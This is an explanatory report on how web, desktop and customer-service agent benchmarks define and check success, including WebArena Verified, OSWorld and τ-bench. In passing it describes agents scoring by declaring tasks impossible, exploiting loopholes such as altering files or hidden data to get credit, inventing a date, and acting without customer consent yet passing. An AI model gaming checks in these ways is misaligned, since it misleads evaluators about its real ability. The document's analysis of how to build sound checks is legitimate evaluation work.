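The instruction had led GPT-4 to declare 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without it, GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks and recognized 12 fewer impossible ones, so its score rose. GPT-3.5 completed slightly fewer feasible tasks without the instruction and almost stopped recognizing impossible ones, so its score fell. The students, who had much the same guidelines as the models, recognized all seven impossible tasks in their sample.

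The instruction's effect on the overall score depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks are impossible. At GPT-4's rates, the instruction would have raised the score if more than about 12% of the tasks had been impossible, but only 4.4% were. Evaluators should therefore report results for possible and impossible tasks separately, so that readers can tell whether an agent is good at the tasks or quick to give up on them.

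An agent can also earn some credit by giving up. One that answered "N/A" to every request without opening a page would score 4.4% on WebArena, compared with 5.05% for Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the experiment.

### Copies of websites and live websites

WebArena uses copies of websites because live sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs and change their content and settings without warning. Two agents given the same instructions a month apart on a live site may face different tasks. An evaluator who runs a copy can also read its database and reset it.

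But a copy of a website stays the same while the web changes. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) addresses this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions with designs from different eras of the web. All versions share the same 231 goals and data, so any difference in an agent's score between them is due to the design. Agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to these changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single version.

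*TimeWarp*'s shop generates a unique confirmation code after each order. An agent can report the code only if it has placed an order, so checking the agent's answer can provide evidence of a purchase without access to the shop's database.

Copies are also more reliable than real sites. When *WAREX* simulated network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups on three benchmarks, including WebArena, success rates dropped significantly. A success rate measured on a copy without such failures is therefore likely to overstate the agent's success on the open web.

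Live sites avoid this problem but make success harder to check. The cheapest flight for next Friday may change within the hour, making a stored reference answer wrong. The evaluator also cannot query the airline's database to see whether a booking exists. WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, therefore uses an LLM judge that reads the agent's answer and screenshots from the run. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of such judges, describes this as a way to decide whether a task is complete without human annotators.

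A judge can accept many routes and wordings, and it doesn't need a separate program for every task. But it can only judge what the screenshots show. If an agent adds a pair of shoes to a basket and never opens the basket, the screenshots may not confirm the size, whereas a query to the shop's database would. The judge can also misread the screenshots.

Online-Mind2Web is another benchmark on live sites. According to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, an entry to its leaderboard needs scores from both human reviewers and an LLM judge called WebJudge, and the human score is the main one. Careerflow provides the reviewers, so it has an interest in this arrangement, but the reason it gives is sound: WebJudge is an approximation of human judgement.

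Even a perfect judge can't reliably score a vague task. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager and found ambiguous requests and differences in how evaluators ran the tests. They wrote a stricter version with clear guidelines, on which OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from early 2025, scored 68.6%. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. Because both the tasks and the procedure changed, we can't tell from the gap how many of the original passes were wrong. Still, a WebVoyager success rate means little without the exact wording of the tasks and the rules for running them. For a live site, those rules should at least specify which dates to use in a booking and how to score a run that the site blocks.

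### Page content and server records

On a self-hosted site, the evaluator can check the page or the server's records for the result. Suppose the task is to create a support ticket. If an agent fills in the form correctly but never submits it, the right text is on the page but the server has no new ticket. A test that reads the form's fields would wrongly pass the agent.

In WorkArena, a 2024 benchmark of office tasks on the business software platform ServiceNow, after the agent submits a form, the checker looks up the new record on the server and compares its fields with the required values. This check still works if the page is redesigned, while a locator that finds a page element by its name in the code can break.

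But some results never reach the server's records. Sorting a list or typing a message without sending it may change only what the user sees. WebArena has tasks that ask for such an unsent draft. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, excluded these tasks from their tests because they considered them inherently impossible to evaluate. To include them, an evaluator would have to read the page, where the draft is still visible.

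### How WebArena Verified rewrote the checks

In *WebArena Verified* (2025), El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues audited all 812 WebArena tasks. They kept the websites, clarified ambiguous requests and repaired or replaced the tests, which cut false failures by about 11% for the one agent they evaluated.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* replaces free-text answers with a form in which the agent gives the type of task (retrieving data, navigating to a page or changing something), a status such as "success", and any data it found. A program converts the data to a standard format and then requires an exact match with the expected answer. For a task about monthly orders, "Jan" and "January" both become "january", so the agent can use either.

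The request also specifies the format. One WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. The new version asks for the name, state and zip code, according to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*. Its example of a badly formatted answer, from an agent on the leaderboard, gives a long address for the airport at Buffalo. That answer also omits Niagara Falls International Airport, so its content was wrong too. With separate fields, a program can tell a missing airport from an unusual address.

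Requiring the agent to name the type of task prevents some false passes. In the original benchmark, an agent that was supposed to retrieve data could pass some tasks by reaching the right page, even if it never returned the data. But the requirement also makes part of the score depend on how the agent describes its work. If the user asks the agent to open a page and it does so, but reports the task as retrieval, the run fails.

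WebArena Verified also dropped the language model from its checks. Where an answer format alone was not enough, the benchmark's designers rewrote the request. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives the example of a task that asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check this exactly, which makes the scoring more reliable, but the test is narrower. The agent no longer has to decide what counts as a criticism, and it can ignore a serious complaint in a three-star review.

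For impossible tasks, agents have to report a specific status, such as "not found", "permission denied" or "action not allowed", instead of "N/A". ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* estimates that a blind guess among M statuses would be right about 1/M of the time, so giving up early earns less credit. Requiring a specific status also creates a new kind of false fail. If the site won't let an agent delete a project, the agent may correctly conclude that the task is impossible but report "action not allowed" when the reference is "permission denied". An agent can also still pass by guessing "not found" after barely looking for a phone number.

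### Network events and agents that use an API

The largest change is to the state checks. As the agent works, the browser logs its traffic with the site. Each entry, or network event, includes the address, the kind of request and the site's response code. The checker searches the log for an event that shows success. For the task "Open my todos page", it looks for a successful visit to the to-do list's address. For a new forum post, it can look for the browser's submission of the form and the redirect that follows.

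This method works the same way on every site and doesn't depend on page layout. Evaluators can also rescore old runs from the logs without restarting the websites, for example after they correct a test.

However, a request is only evidence of a change. If the test accepts any matching event in the log, an agent that posts the question and then deletes it will pass, even though the final state contains no post. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* acknowledges that the log can't confirm that particular text appears on the page.

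A test based on network events can also require the agent to take a specific route by checking which page it came from. In one ServiceNow example, the agent has to open a product from the search page, so an agent that reached the same product through a category menu would fail. The example only illustrates the format, so it doesn't show how many of the benchmark's tasks have such a condition. Even without the condition, the test requires the browser to send a particular request.

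That requirement excludes agents that work through an API. Chow and colleagues built one, called Baya, as a defence against malicious instructions on web pages. Before it sees any content from the site, Baya turns the user's request into a program that calls the site's functions directly. It can create the forum post without submitting the form in the benchmark's browser, but the run would count as a failure because the expected event is missing from the log. Requiring that event causes the same problem as comparing an agent's clicks with a recording, but at the level of network requests.

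Chow and colleagues therefore combined the corrected requests from WebArena Verified with WebArena's original checks on answers and site content. The original tests of the browser's address didn't suit Baya either, because Baya doesn't need to open the page. For tasks that used those tests, the researchers asked agents to return information specific to the target page. They also removed 42 of 623 single-site tasks as ambiguous or impossible to complete reliably, leaving 581.

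Browser agents could pass a task under either the new tests or the network check, while Baya could pass only under the new tests, so any bias in this rule favoured the browser agents. Even so, Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks on average across three models, compared with 66.7% for an agent that could use both the browser and the API and 55.1% for one with only the browser. Baya had a lot of help from the documented functions that the researchers had prepared by hand for each site. But under the network check alone, Baya could have scored close to zero on tasks that change a site, however many it completed.

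A test for both kinds of agent should check for the result itself, such as the new post in the forum's database. Network events are a reasonable choice if every agent works through the same browser and the evaluator wants to rescore runs later.

### Where scores stand

In 2023, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks and the students completed 78.24% of theirs. Agents have since almost closed that gap. Steel.dev's *Web navigation benchmark*, a public tracker, lists OpAgent first on the original benchmark with 71.6%, and Chow and colleagues also described OpAgent as the state of the art in 2026. Some entries are hard to interpret. For example, Steel.dev could not establish which model the DeepSky agent used to score 66.9%.

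Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 476 of the 581 audited tasks, or 81.9%. This is slightly above the students' rate, but the tasks and tests differ, and the students had no prepared set of functions. None of the three models that Chow and colleagues used was its developer's strongest, so a higher rate may be possible.

The scaffold greatly affects these scores. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on WebArena Verified with four interfaces for reading and operating websites. The success rate was 67.9% with their own interface and between 26.4% and 57.8% with the others. The lowest score came from an interface that gave the agent cleaned-up text, which often omits details needed to use buttons and input fields.

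High scores on WebArena's few sites don't carry over to all web tasks. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some tasks require the agent to use audio or video. The best agent in its published results, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

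## How success is defined for desktop tasks

A web task usually leaves its result on one site, but the result of a desktop task may be a spreadsheet, a changed setting, an edited photograph or an unsent email. Each application stores its results differently, so the checker must be able to read the results from every application a task involves.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks of this kind on Ubuntu Linux. The tasks use a browser, an email program, a media player, an image editor, a code editor and the LibreOffice office suite, and 101 of them need more than one application.

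### Set-up, getter and metric

The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state the evaluator can save and restore. Before a run, a script restores a saved image of the machine, downloads the files for the task and opens them. It may also arrange windows or move the cursor, so that the agent starts with work already in progress.

The agent then sends mouse and keyboard actions until it declares the task done or impossible. In the original experiments, a run also ended after 15 steps. OSWorld's documentation describes two kinds of function that grade the result after the run ends. A getter fetches evidence, such as a file or a setting, and a metric checks whether it meets the requirement.

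One task asks the agent to save a web page to the desktop as a PDF, with the default filename and no margins. One getter fetches the file from that path, another makes a new PDF from the same page, and the metric compares the two. The evaluator makes this reference PDF during grading, so earlier edits to the page don't cause correct work to fail. Xie and colleagues use the same method for facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count.

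The getters read each application differently:

| Application | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The saved document, spreadsheet or presentation |
| Thunderbird (email) | Settings and data in the user's profile folder |
| VLC (media player) | The player's own web interface, its settings file, or a file it produced |
| Chrome | The running browser, through a tool that can inspect it |
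| VS Code (code editor) | The settings file, or an extension that the researchers wrote to report the editor's internal state |
| GIMP (image editor) | The image file or the settings file |

If the result exists only on the screen, the getter can read the accessibility tree, the operating system's description of windows, buttons and text for screen readers. OSWorld checks unsent emails this way. Chow and colleagues left this kind of task out of their web tests.

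The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions. Writing and checking the success test took about two hours per task, and the whole benchmark took about 1,800 hours of work.

### Checking a spreadsheet

In one task, from a copy of the task files on Hugging Face, the user has a spreadsheet of personal data open and wants a new sheet called "Sheet2". The agent has to merge cells A1 to C1 and write "Demographic Profile" there in bold white text on blue (#0000ff). Below that, it has to add three pivot tables, which summarise the rows of a larger table by group. These should show the percentages for sex, civil status and highest level of education, stacked with a blank line between them.

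When the agent stops, the evaluator does the following:

1. It brings the spreadsheet's window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so the agent passes even if it forgot to save.
2. It fetches `DemographicProfile.xlsx` from the user's home folder and downloads a reference file with the correct result.
3. It compares the pivot tables on Sheet2 in the two files by four properties: their row fields, column fields, data fields and filters.
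4. It checks that cell A1 has the exact text, bold type, a white font and the exact blue.

The task succeeds only if both comparisons pass. As the rules are written, they would treat some possible files like this:

| Sheet2 after the run | Verdict | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as requested, but unsaved | Pass | Yes, since the request doesn't mention saving |
| Light blue instead of #0000ff | Fail | Yes |
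| Cells A1 to C1 not merged | Pass | No, the user asked for this |
| No blank line between the pivot tables | Pass | No, the user asked for this too |
| Right percentages, but categories run across the sheet where the reference has them running down | Fail | No, the request allows either layout |
| Everything correct, but in a copy with a new filename | Fail | Debatable |

Neither rule examines the original sheet. An agent that damaged some of the user's data while building the tables could therefore pass.

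The reference file is only one of many correct results, so a comparison with it needs to ignore differences that don't matter. One task asks the agent to export a document as a PDF and keep its name, without saying where to put it. The checker accepts a correct PDF on the desktop or in the home folder, Documents or Downloads. A task to name photographs of mountains accepts 44 names for Everest, including the Nepali name Sagarmatha. It also accepts "Himalayas", which is a mountain range, so an agent that had identified only the region would pass.

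A test can also check something other than what the user wanted. In one task, the user asks for names similar to Carl, but the checker tests only whether the agent's browser is on a particular baby-name site's page for Carl. An agent could pass without giving the user any names, or fail after giving a good list because it ended on another page.

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, such as using GIMP to convert an image to SVG, and the agent passes these by declaring failure. An agent that declared failure on every task would score 8.1%. Only 5 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 scored higher, and the best scored 12.24%.

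### The repair of the benchmark

Xie and colleagues spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before release, but users reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, repaired them with about ten people working for roughly two months (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025).

Some tests had stopped working because the tasks used live websites, which had blocked agents or changed their pages. One speed-testing site had removed the export button that a task required. Other failures happened before the agent took its first action. In one task, the set-up script pressed the down key eight times to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If LibreOffice was still loading, the cursor never reached that line, and the agent had to paste a picture in the wrong place.

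Many problems came from correct work that the tests rejected. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changed the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time left it unchanged. Both methods do what the user asked. The old tests also rejected some spreadsheet formulas that gave the right result in a different way from the reference. For a task that involved joining two data files, the tests didn't allow for different ways of handling the header rows.

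Some supposedly impossible tasks turned out to be possible. The annotators had assumed that VS Code could not show a custom background, but an agent could install an extension that added one. Agents had lost credit for useful solutions that the annotators had not thought of.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the tests rather than the requests, to keep scores comparable. It added reference answers, accepted small differences in colour, and made some tests ignore formatting such as a dollar sign in a currency cell. For text documents, it replaced one strict comparison with a score between 0 and 1. These changes reduce the number of correct results marked as failures, but each added tolerance can also let a real mistake pass, such as a missing dollar sign when the user asked for the currency to appear.

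The team reworded some faulty requests. "Download some image" was possible in a browser but impossible within GIMP, so the team had to specify which program to use. When sites blocked agents, the team added proxies or switched to similar sites. It also moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 machines can run at once.

Evaluators had also been changing the tasks, sometimes to get higher scores. XLANG Lab therefore runs agents itself for its verified leaderboard and publishes their code and trajectories.

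### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

When the repaired version came out in July 2025, the best system scored about 61%. A year later, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on XLANG Lab's newer benchmark, reported 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a scaffold that can run code as well as click, leads with 90.2%. A spreadsheet edited by a script can pass OSWorld's tests just as one edited by hand can.

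Steel.dev also lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The 0.1-point gap between it and Claude Fable 5 is smaller than one task, which is worth almost 0.3 points.

These scores are all above the 72.36% that computer science students achieved in 2024, but the students had never used the software and worked on the original tasks with the original tests. The conditions have changed for agents too. The leading entries had up to 100 steps, and the limit can make a large difference. On Yutori's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, then 85.4% after revising the software that runs the test.

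The research group Epoch AI found that most of the tasks are also short and would take a person only a few minutes. The median task takes six steps. Epoch AI's example of one is filling the background of an already open image with green. High scores on such tasks are weak evidence that an agent can do work that would take a person several hours.

### Success in longer work

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guide, collects receipts from an email account, matches them with charges in a bank account and finds the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting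 the claim.

Like WebArena, OSWorld 2.0 uses self-hosted sites instead of live ones. The researchers built 31 web services, including versions of email, banking and team chat, and can read the services' records at the end of a run. They also made the dates, amounts and message histories agree across services, so an agent can work out the right answer from the evidence.

In ten tasks, a message arrives while the agent is working, and the checker can test the agent's response without following each step. For example, if an email changes an amount, an agent that misses or forgets the email will submit the old figure and fail the check on the final claim.

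When information is missing or contradictory, the agent can write to a simulated user, a language model that answers only from facts supplied for that task. If the right value is available only from this user, its presence in the final claim suggests but doesn't prove that the agent asked, because an agent choosing between two conflicting dates could guess correctly half the time.

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checks each. The evaluator applies these checks to the final state, so the agent can meet them in any order.

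The main score counts a task as complete only if every check passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checks that an agent satisfies per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* results page. *OpenComputer* (2026), another desktop benchmark, reports both measures. The two scores can differ greatly on long tasks. The best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%.

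Requiring every check to pass also makes errors in the checks more costly, just as small errors add up over a long plan. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a perfect run passes is:

0.99^27 = 76%

Almost a quarter of perfect runs would fail, compared with one in a hundred if the task had a single check with the same error rate.

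Most checks are programs that examine files and records. Some requirements are hard to test with a program, such as whether an edited image looks as the user wanted or whether an email suits its context. For these, an LLM judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested each judge's instructions on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones, and accepted the instructions only if several judge models using them graded the results accurately.

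Model-based judgment accounts for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task. That limit works well for the partial score, but a single judged check can still decide whether a task counts as complete in the main score, so the judge may affect the result on more than 11.53% of tasks.

### Finding checks that are too loose or too strict

Before a task enters OSWorld 2.0, it goes through three stages of quality control. First, a coding agent writes tests based on the scoring rules and the expected solutions. Two people then independently complete the task from start to finish and confirm that it is solvable and that the checks cover the main work with sensible weights. Finally, several leading AI agents attempt the task, and the researchers study their trajectories for unexpected solutions. If a stage exposes a problem, the researchers revise the task or its scoring,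 and drop tasks that remain ambiguous or impossible.

The paper gives an example of a check that is too loose. The user asks for the shortest walking route, but the checker tests only whether the route passes through the right points, so a driving route through the same points would pass. Checking the mode of travel and the distance as well would fix this.

The researchers also check whether an agent could get credit without doing the work, by altering files, browser storage or a project's hidden data. They inspect the tasks by hand and have coding agents write tests that try to exploit such loopholes.

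A check that is too strict might reject a correct date because of its format. If a task has a limited number of acceptable answers, the researchers allow for the variations or use an LLM judge with narrow instructions. Otherwise they make the request more specific or remove the task. Like the rewritten tasks in WebArena Verified, this favours work with a clear right answer, which a lot of office work doesn't have.

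The trial runs are probably the most useful stage, since an agent will try things that a person wouldn't think of. But they reveal only the shortcuts that current agents find, so the researchers would need to repeat the runs as agents improve.

### Comparing the whole state

Even a long list of checks can miss damage in a place that no check examines. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no efficient way to detect an agent's side effects. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, avoided this problem by building six small applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose entire contents the checker can read. With s for the state of the applications and s_target for the required state, the score is:

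r = 1 if s = s_target, otherwise 0

Suppose the task is to add "buy milk" to a to-do list. The checker compares all the data with the required state, so an agent that adds the item but also deletes a calendar event fails.

Exact comparison works here because the researchers wrote the applications and know all the data these store. A real desktop constantly changes its logs, temporary files and timestamps, so two equally good runs would almost never leave the machine in the same state, and the evaluator would have to decide which differences to ignore. Exact comparison also can't grade a message the agent has to compose.

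AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs on a simulated Android phone, also reads the state of the device directly. It changes the details of its tasks between runs, so an agent might have to add a contact with one name in the first run and another in the next. The checker looks for the new name in the phone's records, so an agent can't pass by repeating a memorized answer.

Ullrich and colleagues check success by reading stored data, so they could run the same 15 simple tasks with different colours, fonts and content, including dark themes, German text and misleading descriptions. In more than 10,000 runs with seven agents, success rates often varied widely between versions. The small model Kimi-VL-3B averaged 63% success in one version and 4% in another.

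## How success is defined for customer-service and other tool-based tasks

In customer service, the agent rarely receives the whole task at the start. It has to ask what the customer wants, apply the company's written policy, and use tools to change the company's records. The right result depends on both the customer's wishes and the policy, and it often includes information the agent must give the customer.

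Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, created *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) to test agents on this kind of work. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

### A hidden database, a policy and a simulated customer

The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 product types and 1,000 orders. The agent can access it only through tools, seven of which change records.

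The policy sets rules for using these tools. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It can cancel only pending orders. Before any change to the database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. The tools enforce some rules, such as by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply others itself. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

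A language model plays the customer, following an instruction, hidden from the agent, that gives the customer's identity, requests and preferences. The simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls, so it learns what the agent has done only from the agent's messages. It ends the conversation when it has nothing more to ask. The original experiments also limited the agent to 30 actions. The customer's wording changes from run to run, which lets evaluators test whether an agent handles the same request consistently. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to measure this consistency.

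### Scoring the return of a water bottle

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle saves her $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should process the return.

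The score for a run is:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise, each is 0. In this task, the only permitted change is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to Mei's credit card. The messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up any number of records within the limit on actions.

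| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts, gets a "yes" and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets a "yes" and returns the bottle, but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, then exchanges the pet bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle without asking for confirmation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last run breaks the policy but gets full credit, because the database records the return but not the customer's consent. Yao and colleagues use the example of a return made without the customer's confirmation to explain why a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. A τ-bench success rate can therefore include runs that broke the policy.

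The test of the messages has the same weaknesses as WebArena's "must include" check. It would pass an agent that swapped the two amounts and fail one that rounded them to $54 and $42.

### Tasks with one acceptable outcome

A score of 1 is necessary for success only if every correct run ends with the same database. If Mei would have been happy with either option, the test would fail some agents that served her well. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that settle the customer's choices in advance. Another customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants a keyboard with clicky switches. His instruction adds that if no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight is available, he will take one without a backlight. Without that preference, the simulated customer might accept an unlit keyboard in one run and a smaller one in the next.

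To find remaining ambiguities, the researchers ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each task, read the trajectory, revised the instruction and tried again. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those with zero or low success rates, since a task that an agent never completes may be hard or may have the wrong expected outcome. Of 40 failed GPT-4o runs that they later read, four still failed because of a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrects more expected actions and ambiguous tasks. Many of these corrections came from an audit by Amazon and other outside contributors.

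Mei's task shows how easily a task can allow a second outcome. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, and her instruction doesn't specify which. The outcome is certain to be unique only if she has no gift card on her account.

The policy also has to remove the agent's discretion. If the airline cancels a flight and an eligible passenger asks for compensation, the agent can offer a certificate worth exactly $100 per passenger. It can't offer one unprompted or give subjective recommendations. When the policy requires a refusal, the expected final database is often the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing can also match it.

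These restrictions exclude many ordinary service requests. A customer may want advice on which of two laptops to buy, or may not have decided what they want. A complaint about a late delivery might end equally well with a refund, a replacement or a voucher. In such cases, the checker has no single correct database to compare with the result.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) examines whether a simulated customer with a complaint agrees to a resolution or breaks off the conversation. Customers tended to break off earlier with weaker agents, but keeping them talking didn't necessarily lead to agreement. This method allows many resolutions, but an evaluator would also need to check what the agent promised, because an agent could win agreement by offering a refund that the company would never pay.

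A customer's request can be vague as long as the goal is fixed. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tests an agent that generates a small on-screen form for the customer to fill in. The researchers removed an average of 4.8 details per task from the customer's request, and the agent had to find them in the database or ask for them. Two annotators checked each task for problems such as a request that sounded unnatural or gave away the missing details. A run counts as a success only if the resulting database exactly matches the reference database.

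### When the customer also has to act

The customers in τ-bench can only talk, but a customer with a faulty phone may have to restart it or change its settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has a phone and 30 tools for reading and changing the phone's state. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. Advani used this benchmark, also written tau2-bench, to study false reports of success.

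The researchers built the telecom tasks from small problems, each with three kinds of function:

- One creates the problem, for example by turning on airplane mode.
- Another solves it, for example by turning airplane mode off.
- A third tests the final state, for example by checking that the phone's service is connected.

They combined these problems into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. A program confirmed that the reference solution fixed each fault and that the fault remained until every step of the solution was complete.

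τ²-bench scores its telecom tasks only by testing the final state, though its other tasks can also include tests of what the agent said or which actions it took. In the telecom tasks, the agent can take the diagnostic steps in any order. However, if it restored the connection and also moved the customer to a more expensive plan, the run would pass unless a test covered the plan.

The score also depends on how well the agent explains to the customer what to do. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent controlled the phone itself and had to solve the same faults without guiding a customer. Having to guide the customer reduced success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. Both models are old, but the comparison shows how an evaluator can tell whether an agent has difficulty solving the fault or guiding the customer.

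Mistakes by the simulated customer can affect the score too. Annotators read some of the conversations and counted errors, including critical ones that made the task impossible to complete:

| Domain | Conversations | With any customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Retail | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 | 3 |

If the simulated customer makes a critical error, the agent can't pass the run, however well it does its own work. Barres and colleagues think the simulated customer makes fewer errors in telecom because it can read the phone's status instead of making something up. Retail and telecom differ by only three conversations in critical errors, but the difference in all errors is large enough to support this explanation.

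### Unintended changes

AppWorld's tests are a compromise between comparing the whole database and testing a few conditions. They allow some changes and forbid the rest.

*ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as a set of 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. The agent writes code to operate the apps, and each task needs an average of 9.8 calls to them. At the end of a run, hand-written tests check the final state of the database. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, these tests accept different valid solutions but check for collateral damage, meaning changes the task didn't call for.

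Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a friend for half of a dinner. A test of this kind could require one new payment of the right amount to the right person and allow any wording in the payment note. It would fail a run that also paid someone else or deleted an email.

The difference between the three methods is easier to see with sets. Let C be the changes the agent made, R the changes the task requires, and A the changes the evaluator allows:

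| Benchmark | Condition for the records | In words |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | C = R | The required changes and no others |
| τ²-bench telecom | R ⊆ C | At least the required changes |
| AppWorld | R ⊆ C ⊆ A | The required changes, and nothing outside the allowed ones |

The third condition is the best choice for most tasks, but it takes more work because the test writer has to think of every harmless change a good run might make. For example, opening an email may mark it as read.

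### Required and forbidden events

Some failures don't show in the final state, so *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) scores events during the run as well as the result. It checks that required events ("milestones") happen and that forbidden events ("minefields") don't. The benchmark, from Apple, has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

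1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct details, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the correct details, after the first two milestones.
4. The message database contains a message to the exact phone number with roughly the right text.

The checker gives each milestone a similarity score between 0 and 1. It tries every way of matching the milestones to turns in the run that keeps the required order, and takes the highest average. If the run touches a minefield, the score for the whole run becomes 0:

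score = milestone score × (1 if the run avoids every minefield, otherwise 0)

A minefield can detect when an agent invents information. In one scenario, the agent needs today's date but has no tool for finding it. GPT-4 made up a date and passed it to a tool that calculates the time between two dates. That call was a minefield, so the run scored 0. Checking the phone's records would not have revealed the mistake, because the calculation didn't change them.

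Like other tests of the steps an agent takes, milestones can penalize an agent that reaches the right result another way. An agent that asked the user for the phone number instead of searching the contacts would lose credit for the second milestone even if it sent the right message. τ-bench requires one final database state but lets the agent look things up in any order, so Lu and colleagues are inaccurate when they criticize it for requiring one predetermined sequence of actions.

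ToolSandbox produces a partial score, so anyone who wants a success rate has to choose a threshold. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a run as a success if it scores more than 0.55. With four milestones, a run that fully met three and missed one would score 0.75 and pass. A success rate calculated this way can't be compared with one from τ-bench, where a single missing amount fails the run.

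*TOBench* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) combines several kinds of check into a single pass-or-fail score. It includes 67 customer-service tasks in areas such as insurance and travel, where the agent may have to read images, listen to audio or produce a document. Programs check the format and the results of tool calls, LLM judges assess the content, and the run succeeds only if it passes every check. Some checks use the log to confirm that the agent got its information from a tool, so a correct guess can fail. Across the whole benchmark, the best model completed 41.0% of tasks, compared with 94.0% for people.

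### Progress since 2024

In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o was the best agent, succeeding on 61.2% of shop tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports a success rate of about 85% for the best text agents, which used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 that have since been replaced by newer ones. Voice agents are tested on the same tasks with the same checks, and their best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

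Tasks are harder when the agent has to find the relevant policy itself. When Sierra released a set of banking tasks with 698 company documents in March 2026, GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks. It still completed only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules and carrying out the right actions.

### How companies count a resolved case

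A company serving real customers has no expected database for each conversation. It usually reports a resolution rate, which depends largely on what the customer does after the agent's last answer. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, publishes detailed rules for this:

| What the customer does | How Intercom counts it |
|---|---|
| Replies "Ok thanks" after an answer | Confirmed resolution |
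| Leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Assumed resolution |
| Leaves because the answer was frustrating, and Fin doesn't detect this | Assumed resolution |
| Asks for a person, then goes silent when the system is set to collect more details | Resolution |
| Asks for a person, and Fin passes on the conversation | Not a resolution |
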